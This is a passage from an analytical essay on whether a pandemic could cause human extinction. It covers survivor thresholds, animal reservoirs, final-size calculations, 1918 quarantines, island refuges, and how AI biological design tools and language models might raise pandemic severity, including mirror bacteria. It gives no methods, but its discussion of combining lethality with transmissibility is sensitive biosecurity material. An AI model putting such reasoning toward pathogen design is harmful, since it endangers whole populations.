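Five hundred survivors would not be enough if they could not find each other. If 360,000 people survived at random around the world, a city of a million would have about 45 of them. Animals in a sparse population may breed or survive less well because they have too few companions, which biologists call an Allee effect. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that disease can drive a host with an Allee effect extinct even when transmission is density-dependent, because the epidemic only has to push numbers below the level at which the population begins to shrink by itself.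 Humans probably have such a threshold because they depend heavily on cooperation, but they can also search for other survivors and travel to join them. A large population is still the strongest protection that humans have and the Christmas Island rats lacked.

### Other hosts and the environment

A reservoir undermines the density argument, because the pathogen can persist without the species it is killing. Black rats may have been a reservoir on Christmas Island, since most of them survived infection and could keep infecting the native rats however few remained. The chytrid fungus persists in tolerant frog species and in tadpoles, which carry it in their mouthparts. It also spreads through water. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome, which has killed millions of North American bats since 2006, survives in the caves where they hibernate, so a bat that returns to a nearly empty cave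 can still catch the disease.

Many human pathogens have other hosts. Carlson and colleagues report that more than 500 virus species infect both humans and other animals, and that the virus behind COVID-19 has been found in 35 animal species across five continents. A new human disease could therefore establish itself in wildlife and return to people after the first wave had ended. MacPhee and Greenwood think repeated outbreaks of this kind over several years are a more plausible route to extinction than one overwhelming epidemic.

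However, an animal reservoir alone is not enough for a disease to drive humans extinct. Rabies has wild hosts on most continents and kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, yet it causes only tens of thousands of human deaths a year, because people catch it from animals and hardly ever from each other. For a reservoir to threaten the whole species, animals would have to infect people in nearly every inhabited place, or start new epidemics that spread between people and reached nearly all the survivors.

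People can also act against a reservoir once they know about it. Vaccine baits have eliminated rabies from foxes in much of Europe. In the United States, conservationists vaccinate black-footed ferrets against plague because the ferrets live among prairie dogs, which also catch it. Such programmes need laboratories, factories and staff, which might be unavailable in a severe enough pandemic. Scattered survivors could still take simpler measures, such as avoiding the animals that carry the disease, if they could identify them.

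### Transmission that does not fall with density

Some animals meet about as many others after a population crash as before. This is often true of sexual contacts, since an animal may seek out a mate even when few are left. Biologists call transmission through such contacts frequency-dependent, because an animal's risk of infection depends on the share of the population that is infected rather than the number. In the simplest model, where every case is fatal, the ratio of infected to healthy animals grows at the same rate however few are left, and the outbreak ends only when all are dead. If some recover and become immune, they account for a growing share of contacts, and the outbreak can end while some animals are still alive.

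The Tasmanian devil is a test case for this model. Devils spread an infectious cancer when they bite each other, often during the mating season, and McCallum and colleagues describe it as a threat to the species' survival. Devils have nevertheless persisted. Some can mount an immune response to the tumour, and genes related to resistance have evolved rapidly in the population. The simple model includes neither immune responses nor evolution.

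Some human contacts depend on population density and others do not. A bus would carry fewer passengers after a large fall in population, but people would still live in households, and survivors might gather in the few places that had food. Ryder, Miller and colleagues (2007) modelled such mixtures in *Host-parasite population dynamics under combined frequency- and density-dependent transmission*, and found that extinction becomes possible even if only a small part of transmission happens through contacts that do not depend on density. A fall in density therefore would not guarantee that some humans survived.

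But the hosts in these models keep meeting each other no matter how many have died. People who hear that a lethal disease is spreading stay at home, close roads and turn strangers away, so their contacts can fall much faster than the population does. This deliberate avoidance probably protects humans more than any natural threshold does, but it works only if people recognise the danger before most of them are infected.

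### Worldwide dispersal and shared dependence

Humans live on every continent and on thousands of islands, but this wide range protects them from disease less than it would protect some other animals. A frog's body is about as warm as its surroundings, so a warm, dry valley can protect it from a fungus that prefers cool, damp conditions. Hawaiian birds are safe in the mountains because the malaria parasite cannot develop in a cold mosquito. The human body stays at about 37 °C in any climate, so climate would offer much less protection against a disease that passes directly from person to person. Living in many places would help against such a disease mainly where it keeps groups of people isolated from each other.

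Travel has reduced that isolation. Scheele and colleagues write that global trade has recreated a "functional Pangaea" for wildlife diseases, after the ancient supercontinent where no ocean separated land animals. Frogs in Australia and Central America were safe from an Asian fungus until people shipped amphibians between continents. People travel far more than frogs do, and the 1918 influenza reached nearly every human community before commercial air travel existed. A large human population spread across many countries is therefore not equivalent to many separate populations, each with its own chance of escaping a disease.

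Disease can also eliminate a species without infecting it. The eelgrass limpet, a small sea snail, depended on eelgrass, and all of its known populations died out after a wasting disease destroyed the plant on both sides of the Atlantic. Humans eat a much wider range of foods, and no known disease attacks all the staple crops at once. But billions of people rely on the same few systems for food, fuel, electricity and medicine, and those systems need workers. A pandemic that killed or frightened away enough farmers, engineers and drivers could starve people in places the infection had never reached.

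## What stops a pandemic from killing everyone?

Even with deaths from hunger included, a pandemic could kill most of humanity and still fall far short of extinction. Suppose 5,000 survivors, a fairly high estimate of the smallest viable population, would be enough to continue the species. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so fewer than 5,000 would be left only if the survival rate fell below about 6 in 10 million. Anyone who avoids infection, recovers or lives where the disease never arrives counts towards the 5,000.

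### People who never catch the disease

Epidemiologists use the final-size equation to estimate how many people escape an epidemic that runs short of healthy people to infect. It is the formula for the share *s* in the previous section, written in another form. If *z* is the share of the population that catches the disease over the whole epidemic, then

*z* = 1 − e^(−R0 × *z*).

Each case has R0 contacts that could pass on the infection. If a share *z* of the population become cases, the average person receives R0 × *z* such contacts. If the contacts fall on people at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0 × *z*). The people who receive none stay healthy, and they make up a share 1 − *z* of the population, so 1 − *z* = e^(−R0 × *z*).

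*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw et al., 2023) puts the R0 of the early COVID-19 virus at about 2.79. With an R0 of 3, the equation gives a *z* of about 94%. If the disease killed half of those it infected, about 47% of all people would die. If it killed 99% of them, about 7% of all people would survive, or about 570 million. About 490 million of these survivors would never have caught the disease. The table shows the number of survivors for other combinations.

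| Infection fatality ratio | R0 = 2 | R0 = 3 | R0 = 5 | R0 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 4.2 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 90% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 880 million | 830 million |
| 99% | 1.8 billion | 570 million | 140 million | 83 million |

Under the equation, fewer than 5,000 people would survive only if R0 were above 14 and the disease killed more than 99.9999% of those it infected. At a lower R0, more than 5,000 people would never be infected. Measles may be contagious enough, but no known disease is that lethal, and it would take millions of cases to establish that one was.

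The equation leaves out population structure, which matters most when few people escape infection. Suppose that R0 is 10, but 1% of people have only a tenth as much contact with infected people as everyone else. Each of them would have one potentially infectious contact on average, instead of ten, and a 37% chance of having none. About 30 million people in this group would never catch the disease. If everyone mixed equally, only about 380,000 people worldwide would escape.

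It also leaves out changes in behaviour. An outbreak shrinks once people cut their contacts by more than two-thirds if R0 is 3, or by more than 90% if R0 is 10. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023), a philosopher's critique of high estimates of existential risk, cites evidence that public-health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may have reduced COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. But Gopal and colleagues point out that lockdowns, travel bans, contact tracing and masks failed to stop the pandemic, and that after nearly three years even China could not contain the more contagious Omicron variant. People would presumably try harder to avoid a disease that killed half its victims, but their need for food would limit how far they could cut their contacts.

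A more serious problem is that people who escape the first epidemic have no immunity. If the disease persisted in animals or long-term carriers, it could return and expose the 490 million people in the example again. The final-size equation describes one epidemic, so it doesn't limit the total from several. But each later outbreak would begin in a sparser population that already knew about the disease.

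### People who survive infection

The same disease can have very different fatality ratios in different places. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) cites a case fatality ratio of 65% for Ebola patients mostly in Africa, and 19% for the few treated in the United States and Europe. For H5N1 bird flu, it cites 60% from the World Health Organization and 14–33% from another study. Medical care can therefore save many people, and the first reports of a new disease may overstate how often it kills.

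Few patients would get a hospital bed in a pandemic that infected most of the world within months, so the relevant fatality ratios are those for untreated patients. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that septicaemic plague, which infects the blood, kills nearly 100% of people without treatment, as rabies does. Gopal and colleagues mention a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the Soviet city of Aralsk, possibly from a weaponised strain, in which all three unvaccinated patients died. Three deaths are weak evidence that the strain was deadlier than ordinary smallpox. Ordinary smallpox kills about 30% of patients, so all three would die by chance about 3% of the time.

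A fatality rate of "nearly 100%" would also leave far more survivors than one of 99.9999%. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99.9% of them, 8.3 million people would survive. Even myxoma at its deadliest left enough Australian rabbits alive for resistance to spread.

Genetic resistance is one reason some people survive a pandemic. About 1% of people of northern European descent carry two copies of a mutation that protects them from most strains of HIV, although the virus entered the human population only about a century ago. If one person in 100,000 were resistant to a new disease, that would be 83,000 people worldwide. Such a mutation may not exist for every disease, and few people would resist several diseases at once. Still, anyone who claims that a disease could kill everyone has to explain why not even one person in a million would resist it.

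### Do deadlier diseases spread less easily?

Many biologists expect a trade-off between how lethal a disease is and how well it spreads, because people who die stop infecting others. A simple model shows the logic. Suppose that each case infects *b* people a day, and that infected people die at a daily rate *d* and recover at a daily rate *r*. Then

R0 = *b* / (*d* + *r*), and the infection fatality ratio is *d* / (*d* + *r*).

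If nothing else changed, a higher death rate would always reduce R0, and natural selection would favour harmless strains. But a pathogen that multiplies faster in the body may be both deadlier and more contagious. The most successful strain then has an intermediate lethality, which depends on how much transmission rises with the death rate. If doubling the death rate always raised the transmission rate *b* by 41%, the strain with the highest R0 would kill 50% of the people it infected, compared with 10% if *b* rose by only 7%.

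Strains deadlier than the optimum can also spread, though less well. In the case where the strain that spreads best kills 50%, suppose its R0 is 10. A strain that killed 90% would then have an R0 of 6, and one that killed 99% would have an R0 of 2. According to the table, a 99% lethal disease leaves 1.8 billion survivors if its R0 is 2 but only 83 million if its R0 is 10, so the trade-off would save about 1.7 billion lives. At the lethality needed to leave fewer than 5,000 people, R0 would be about 0.02, so the disease could not spread.

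This apparently strong barrier to extinction depends on the model's assumption that a disease can become deadlier only by killing people sooner. If most deaths happen after patients stop being infectious, they barely reduce transmission, so selection does little to make the pathogen milder. With COVID-19, for example, people are most infectious around the time symptoms begin, and those who die usually do so weeks later.

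Real diseases give the theory mixed support. The best-known evidence for it is myxoma, whose original strain was replaced by milder ones. However, smallpox persisted for centuries with a fatality ratio of about 30% and, according to Gopal and colleagues, an R0 of 3.5 to 6. They also point to rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which is highly contagious and kills 80–100% of adult rabbits. Young rabbits can spread it without symptoms, so the deaths of adults do not end transmission. Baum and Adams note that the 1918 influenza began mild and became much more virulent.

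Even where the trade-off holds, it may work too slowly to help. Myxoma took years to become milder, but Gopal and colleagues report that Omicron infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing. A lethal disease that spread this fast could finish its first wave before milder strains replaced it.

The trade-off is therefore a tendency of natural evolution. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that evolution is unlikely to produce a disease with the highest levels of lethality, transmissibility and reach, and say that no existing disease combines them. But they point out that each trait exists separately. Chickenpox and the common cold-sore virus, though rarely fatal, can each infect more than 95% of a population. That is weaker evidence than it may seem that one disease could combine them, because one trait can interfere with another. Rabies,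 for example, spreads mainly through bites. We can't infer from the trade-off alone whether AI-assisted design could remove such conflicts.

### Communities that shut themselves off

The final-size equation also assumes that the disease can reach everyone. In 1918, some communities kept influenza out. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) uses newspapers, official records and death certificates to study 14 Alaskan localities. Eight of them recorded no deaths from influenza or pneumonia during the territory's first wave, although trails and railways connected them to infected places. These eight restricted travel, set up quarantine stations on the trails and posted armed guards. The largest, Fairbanks, had about 3,500 residents and kept its restrictions for 80 days.

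Warning alone did not keep influenza out of Alaska. The government there heard about the disease in late September 1918 and imposed a quarantine at its ports in October. Nome quarantined the passengers of the season's last steamship for a few days, then let them go because none showed symptoms. Influenza and pneumonia killed 334 people in Nome, or 8.5% of the population. Some Alaskan communities lost more than 90% of their people, so whether quarantine worked could decide whether a settlement survived.

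Khakurel and colleagues could study only places with surviving records and found little information about measures in later waves. A small Alaskan town in winter is also much easier to close than a modern city. Still, people who didn't yet know that a virus caused influenza kept it out for months with guards and roadblocks.

Islands had similar results. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports on border controls in 11 places. American Samoa, New Caledonia, Tasmania and mainland Australia kept all passengers and crew from going ashore for five to seven days, and all four delayed the disease. American Samoa recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost 19–22% of its population, the worst death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic. Fiji and Tahiti released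 passengers without symptoms, and their partial quarantines failed.

Influenza reached three of the four places between 1919 and 1921, and the Australian mainland kept it out for only a few months. McLeod and colleagues could identify just one area of the South Pacific, the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands of Fiji, with no reported arrival by 1922. Quarantine mostly delayed the disease. The delay was valuable, since Tasmania had one of the lowest death rates in the world when influenza finally arrived, but a disease that stayed as lethal as ever would remain a threat to the places that had kept it out.

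Most countries that tried to keep influenza out in 1918 acted too late or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons. Slow travel also helped those that succeeded. Ships had often been at sea so long that any outbreak on board ended before they reached port, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. By 2009, commercial flights served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* calls timely quarantine "unrealistic" for most of them.

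COVID-19 showed that governments can still close borders in the age of air travel. Western Australia, a state of about 2.7 million people, had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people by 18 January 2022, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. It kept cases this low while exporting more than half of Australia's goods by value, mostly from mining. Baum and Adams also count China as a refuge for the first two years of the pandemic, even though it has a long land border and the pandemic began there.

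Both refuges struggled against Omicron. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, and Shanghai locked down so strictly that food ran short. Baum and Adams conclude that a place that still trades may be unable to keep out a disease as contagious as Omicron, and that only complete isolation might work. But a deadlier disease would give people a much stronger reason to stay closed. By 2022, vaccines had made COVID-19 far less dangerous, so Western Australia's decision to reopen is weak evidence of what it would have done if half of those infected were dying.

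Having more separate communities also makes it more likely that at least one will escape infection. If 100 communities each had only a 10% chance of keeping a disease out, and their chances were independent, the probability that all would fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In reality the chances are not independent, because the same late warning, fuel shortage or false belief that healthy-looking travellers are safe could cause most of them to fail together.

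### Islands as refuges

A few researchers have asked which countries would be most likely to preserve a modern society through an extreme pandemic. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people on criteria including remoteness, social cohesion and the ability to produce their own food and energy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64, and ScienceAlert reports that no other country reached 0.50. The same three led a later ranking in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021), which used 14 indices and drew on data from COVID-19.

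A score of 0.71 is an average of several national characteristics, not a 71% chance of survival, and choosing or weighting those characteristics differently would change it. A country could also score well on food and energy but fail because one infected person landed before the airports closed. One of the researchers told the New Zealand magazine North & South that the idea behind the work was to close the borders completely. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that they had not examined how fast a country could do this once a threat appeared elsewhere, or whether large islands within countries, such as Tasmania, would make better refuges.

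Closing an island's borders also gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Few islands make all their own fuel, medicines and machine parts, and a wealthy island might have to turn away desperate people. Closed borders can't keep out birds either, and *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) lists diseases that birds carry among the dangers to islands.

But a refuge can reduce the risk of extinction without a modern economy or a high chance of success. Iceland's population is more than 70 times the threshold of 5,000, so humanity would not be extinct if Iceland alone stayed free of a disease that killed everyone else. Snyder-Beattie and Alley suggest building special refuges against pandemics, with teams that rotate in and out and extensive tests that don't depend on knowing which pathogen to look for. People would already be inside when an outbreak began, so nobody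 would have to close a border in time.

### Vaccines, protective equipment and clean air

Isolation is more useful if it lasts until a vaccine or treatment arrives. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines saved 20 million lives in 2021. But it took 586 days to develop those vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The United States aims to make a vaccine widely available to its residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, but Omicron spread through Europe faster than that.

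Vaccines are also specific to the diseases they are made for. *The four pillars*, an essay on biological defence, argues that preparing countermeasures for a list of known threats works well against natural diseases but seems "ultimately doomed against a determined adversary", who could choose something that isn't on the list. The essay favours defences that work against any pathogen. This is a good reason not to rely on vaccines alone, but they are still worth having. Survivors in a refuge could wait years for one, as long as someone with a working laboratory was still alive to make it.

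Most people would have to stay at home for months, which is possible only while essential workers keep supplying food, water and electricity. Gopal and colleagues base their "wildfire" scenario on this weakness. A wildfire pandemic is visibly lethal and so contagious that it infects most essential workers even while everyone else stays at home. Some workers die, and others reasonably refuse to risk infecting their families. Once supplies fail, people leave home to look for them, spread the disease further and disrupt the remaining services. Fear could start this process even if the true risk of infection was low.

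A wildfire pandemic would also cause deaths that calculations based on R0 and fatality ratio leave out. Gopal and colleagues estimate that the loss of industrial fertiliser alone would starve 3 billion people. If a disease with an R0 of 3 and a fatality ratio of 50% left 4.4 billion people alive, and 3 billion of them starved, 1.4 billion would remain. That probably overstates the deaths from hunger, since there would be far fewer people to feed, but other failures would cause more deaths.

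Even so, collapse is much less severe than extinction, and Gopal and colleagues present the scenario as a threat to civilisation. To reduce 570 million survivors to 5,000, the breakdown of services would have to kill more than 99.999% of them. People who grow their own food and draw water from a well depend much less on essential workers. A collapse would also end most long-distance travel, making it harder for the disease to reach these people.

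Better protective equipment could keep essential workers safe enough to continue working. N95 masks block 79–90% of coronavirus particles when people wear them correctly and 57–86% when they wear them loosely. That is very useful for a short visit to a shop but inadequate for months of work beside infected people. If a mask cut a worker's daily chance of infection from 10% to 1%, the worker would still have a 63% chance of infection over 100 days.

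Gopal and colleagues recommend hoods or masks that pump clean air around the wearer's face. Air from a high-grade filter reduces the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold, which would bring the same worker's risk over 100 days down to about 0.1%. Existing devices are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. The researchers want a version that costs about $200 and needs no individual fitting. They also want governments to identify essential workers and stockpile the equipment before a pandemic begins.

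Ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light can protect everyone in a building, including people who deny that a threat exists, without anyone having to wear protective equipment. Snyder-Beattie and Alley note that physical methods of killing microbes are hard to engineer around, but that existing technologies are limited by cost, convenience and practicality.

These measures could prevent most of the deaths in a severe pandemic, but only where someone has paid for them, installed them and kept the power on. Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that every country was unprepared for a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Their remedies could lower the death toll if countries put them in place beforehand, but the worst case is a pandemic that arrives before countries have prepared.

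### Diseases that spread unnoticed

Quarantine, lockdowns and protective equipment depend on someone noticing the danger. In the "stealth" scenario described by Gopal and colleagues, nobody notices until it is too late, because the disease infects most of humanity with mild symptoms or none and causes severe illness or death only years later. HIV has a similarly long delay and a very high fatality rate without treatment, but it spreads slowly. No known disease combines these traits with the speed of a respiratory virus.

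This scenario weakens the case for isolation more than any other. If infected travellers felt well for years, a week's quarantine would be useless, and the Alaskan towns would have had no reason to post guards. Islands would keep receiving tourists and cargo. The disease could also infect most of humanity while being less contagious than a wildfire pathogen, because people would take no precautions against it.

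People wouldn't change their behaviour in response to a pathogen that spread unnoticed, but some would still escape infection by chance. The final-size equation, which leaves out changes in behaviour, gives about 490 million such people for a single epidemic with an R0 of 3. They could protect themselves once the first deaths revealed the danger. The long delay would also give scientists at least a year to look for a treatment, if they recognised the threat early. Antiretroviral drugs, which hold off AIDS indefinitely in people with HIV, are an encouraging precedent, although scientists took about 15 years to develop effective combinations.

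Early detection could restore much of the lost warning. Any disease that spreads around the world has to grow roughly exponentially at first, whatever its symptoms. Gopal and colleagues propose sequencing the genetic material in wastewater, including sewage from aircraft, and looking for any sequence that becomes steadily more common. Such a system could flag a new pathogen even if nobody knew in advance what to look for.

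Governments would then have to act before the disease filled hospitals. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected leaders would order costly restrictions because of deaths that scientists predicted several years ahead, and they expect many people to deny the threat. A remote island might be more willing to close its borders, since it would have less to lose than a large trading country. Without a system to detect the disease early, though, the disease would probably have reached the island long before anyone there saw a reason to close them.

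## Can AI for biology make possible a pandemic worse than any in nature?

No known disease both spreads as easily as measles and kills as reliably as untreated rabies. Evolution may have kept these traits apart, but a person designing a disease wouldn't have to follow the same course. The death tolls of natural pandemics could therefore be a poor guide to how many people a designed one could kill. AI would add to this risk if it helped people design a disease that they couldn't have designed without it.

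*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two ways AI could make biological attacks more dangerous. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could let more people cause harm that a few experts can already cause. Biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data, could raise the "ceiling of harm", the worst harm that the most skilled people can cause. The table shows how the two effects combine.

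| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | A few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause the same harm |
| With design tools | A few people can cause worse harm | More people can cause the worse harm |

Wider access mainly makes attacks more frequent, which raises *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, in the formula *p* × (1 − *Q*). A higher ceiling lowers *Q*, the chance that a catastrophe stops short of an existential one. Wider access could also make a catastrophe more severe, because if many groups could each release a disease, several might do so at once and together kill more people than any one of them would alone.

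The two kinds of software also overlap. Sandbrink thought that language models might eventually become better at biological design than specialised tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, has already designed new proteins by itself, and that laboratory experiments confirmed they worked.

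### Evidence on access

Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet the cult never produced an effective biological weapon. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant able to troubleshoot experiments might have helped the scientist, although the cult failed for other reasons too. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned through practice and rarely written down. Sandbrink expects AI to help little with manual dexterity, but more with unwritten tips that an expert could put into words and with problems that involve several fields.

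Chan and colleagues tested this kind of help in a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a virology workflow. Access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though it modestly improved their progress through intermediate steps.

A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal in size and 10% of the unaided group had succeeded, the trial would have reliably detected an improvement only if at least about 27% of the aided group had succeeded. The models are also out of date. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk because people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge.

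Language models help much more with work on a computer. In another 2026 study, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks than novices with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. But Chan and colleagues caution that a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can guide an experiment from start to finish.

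Anthropic now treats its most capable models as having "CB-1" (chemical and biological) capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, this means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. This judgement is compatible with the trial, because it concerns a much newer model and people who may have more training than the novices did. It is also about whether the model could help, whereas the trial measured how many people succeeded.

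None of this evidence shows how severe a pandemic AI could make possible, because even if every novice in the trial had completed every task, they would have done only what trained virologists can already do.

### The argument for a higher ceiling

Sandbrink argues that AI could raise the ceiling on how severe a pandemic can be. He starts from the supposed evolutionary trade-off between how lethal a disease is and how well it spreads. Biological design tools might let people overcome this and optimise a pathogen for both. Somebody could then release it, deliberately or by accident. He concludes that humanity might face pathogens "substantially worse than anything nature might create", including some that pose an existential threat.

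Sandbrink described the risks as still largely speculative and noted that the design tools of 2023 could create only proteins with relatively simple, single functions. He also thought bioterrorism with an optimised pathogen was improbable, because very few people would want to do it and it would take considerable skill, time and money.

Even if the tools improve as Sandbrink expects, they might not be able to produce an existential threat. A disease could be far worse than any recorded pandemic and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive, many more than humanity needs to survive. Sandbrink doesn't estimate how severe a pandemic an attacker could cause with design tools.

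Even without the trade-off, isolation, genetic resistance and deliberate avoidance would protect some people. A tool powerful enough to remove one limit on a pandemic might remove others, but all the necessary traits would have to work together in a single organism. Anyone who set out to cause extinction would also be relying on an untested prediction, because experiments on animals or cells cannot measure human survival precisely enough to show that a disease would kill all but one person in a million.

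States, the most capable attackers, also have less motive to cause extinction, because they would want to limit any outbreak they started. Sandbrink writes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. He expects AI to make such weapons more attractive to states by making them more predictable and easier to aim at particular places or populations.

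So the groups with the most resources have the least reason to pursue the worst outcome, while a group like Aum Shinrikyo that has a reason lacks the resources. This mismatch is a real protection, but language models could weaken it by giving small groups more of the expertise that only states have had. That is why Sandbrink worries most about the two kinds of AI together. Governments could also lose control of a weapon they meant to be limited.

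### What AI can and cannot design

The first thorough assessment of these tools was the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written by a committee that the US Department of Defense sponsored. The report considered three harmful uses, in order of increasing biological complexity.

The committee found that existing tools could design toxins, but that the threat would probably remain local because a toxin doesn't reproduce and can harm only the people it reaches directly. To help modify an existing pathogen, the tools might predict a few specific features related to disease severity, but they were limited by a shortage of data and by the difficulty of modelling many biological interactions at once. The committee found no tool that could design a new virus, and it knew of no dataset that could be used to train one. By comparison, AlphaFold, which predicts protein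 structures, was trained on about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment.

Part of the last finding is already out of date. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that a biological foundation model, a large AI model adaptable to many tasks in biology, had generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. They call it the first case of generative AI design at the scale of a whole genome. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests found 16 of the AI-designed viruses to be viable, with genetic sequences that differed substantially from known ones.

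These viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The researchers also started from a small, familiar phage. Chan and colleagues cite later research suggesting that the method finds viable phages only among close evolutionary relatives of known ones. Longer sequences from the same family of models lack many features of natural genomes. Chan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown that AI could design a new human pathogen that worked in experiments.

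The phages make the National Academies committee's finding about designing viruses out of date, but not its broader conclusion about pandemics. Researchers can quickly test whether a phage multiplies in a dish of bacteria. But no single laboratory test can measure everything a human pandemic depends on, including how the pathogen behaves in different tissues, how immune systems respond and how infected people move around.

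Chan and colleagues describe separate achievements that people often confuse. Predicting a protein's structure is different from designing a protein that works, and a working protein is much simpler than a complete genome. An organism that can grow is not necessarily dangerous, and a dangerous one may be unable to spread. The model ESM3, for example, generated a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. This was impressive, but the protein had one function, which researchers could easily observe.

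Bengio and colleagues also write that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. This is the most direct claim that AI has begun to raise the limit on how severe a pandemic could be. But a design is only a prediction until somebody tests it, and they note that AI-generated protein designs often fail to function as intended.

The lack of published experiments offers only limited reassurance. Bengio and colleagues point out that national laws and international treaties restrict research into whether AI can help develop weapons, and that governments often classify the relevant data. Responsible scientists would not perform the decisive experiment, and a secret weapons programme that did so would not publish it. Some of the models' present limits also result from their developers' choices. The team behind Evo 2, one of the leading models, tried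 to exclude viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers have since restored a modest ability in one narrow task.

Because a direct test is out of the question, the National Academies' committee recommended watching for earlier signs. Models learn from data, so if a large, reliable dataset linking viral genomes to the severity or spread of disease appeared, that would be a reason to check what new models could do. Watching for such datasets could provide some warning, but it would miss any that a government or company kept secret.

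### Novel weapons and the help that experts get

Anthropic has a second threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic believes limits the development of such weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

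The latest result is for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which participants, including a team of phage experts, used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

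The exercise is not a precise measurement, but it suggests that AI can save experts a great deal of time without yet giving them a workable plan for something new. The blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that the company has not made clear what score would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September judgement, points out that the judgement depends heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. Such tests are hard for outsiders to repeat.

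Anthropic also changed the threshold during the year. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among its changes. The company acknowledges that its models may already provide significant help, so the old wording could have led to a different verdict. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi worries that the new wording leaves out every route to a novel weapon except replacing experts.

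That objection matters for the ceiling. A model that could replace a rare expert would let more groups do what the best experts can already do, whereas raising the ceiling means letting those experts do something none of them can do now. A model might do that without being able to replace any of them, so CB-2 is closer to a test of access at the highest level of skill. A novel weapon also isn't necessarily worse than a known one, since it might be new only in how it avoids detection or treatment.

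A higher ceiling would help experts first. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Intentions are hard to judge in such cases because much dangerous research resembles ordinary medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These states already have experts, so AI may help them less in relative terms, but Chan and colleagues warn that even a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

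### Mirror bacteria

The most worrying proposal for an organism that could escape natural limits is a mirror bacterium rather than a fine-tuned virus. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

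In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues, 38 scientists including two Nobel laureates, warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria using molecules that fit the normal forms of bacterial molecules, much as a right-handed glove fits a right hand. Mirror bacteria might therefore evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. The viruses and microscopic predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The group feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in a large share of species, including humans.

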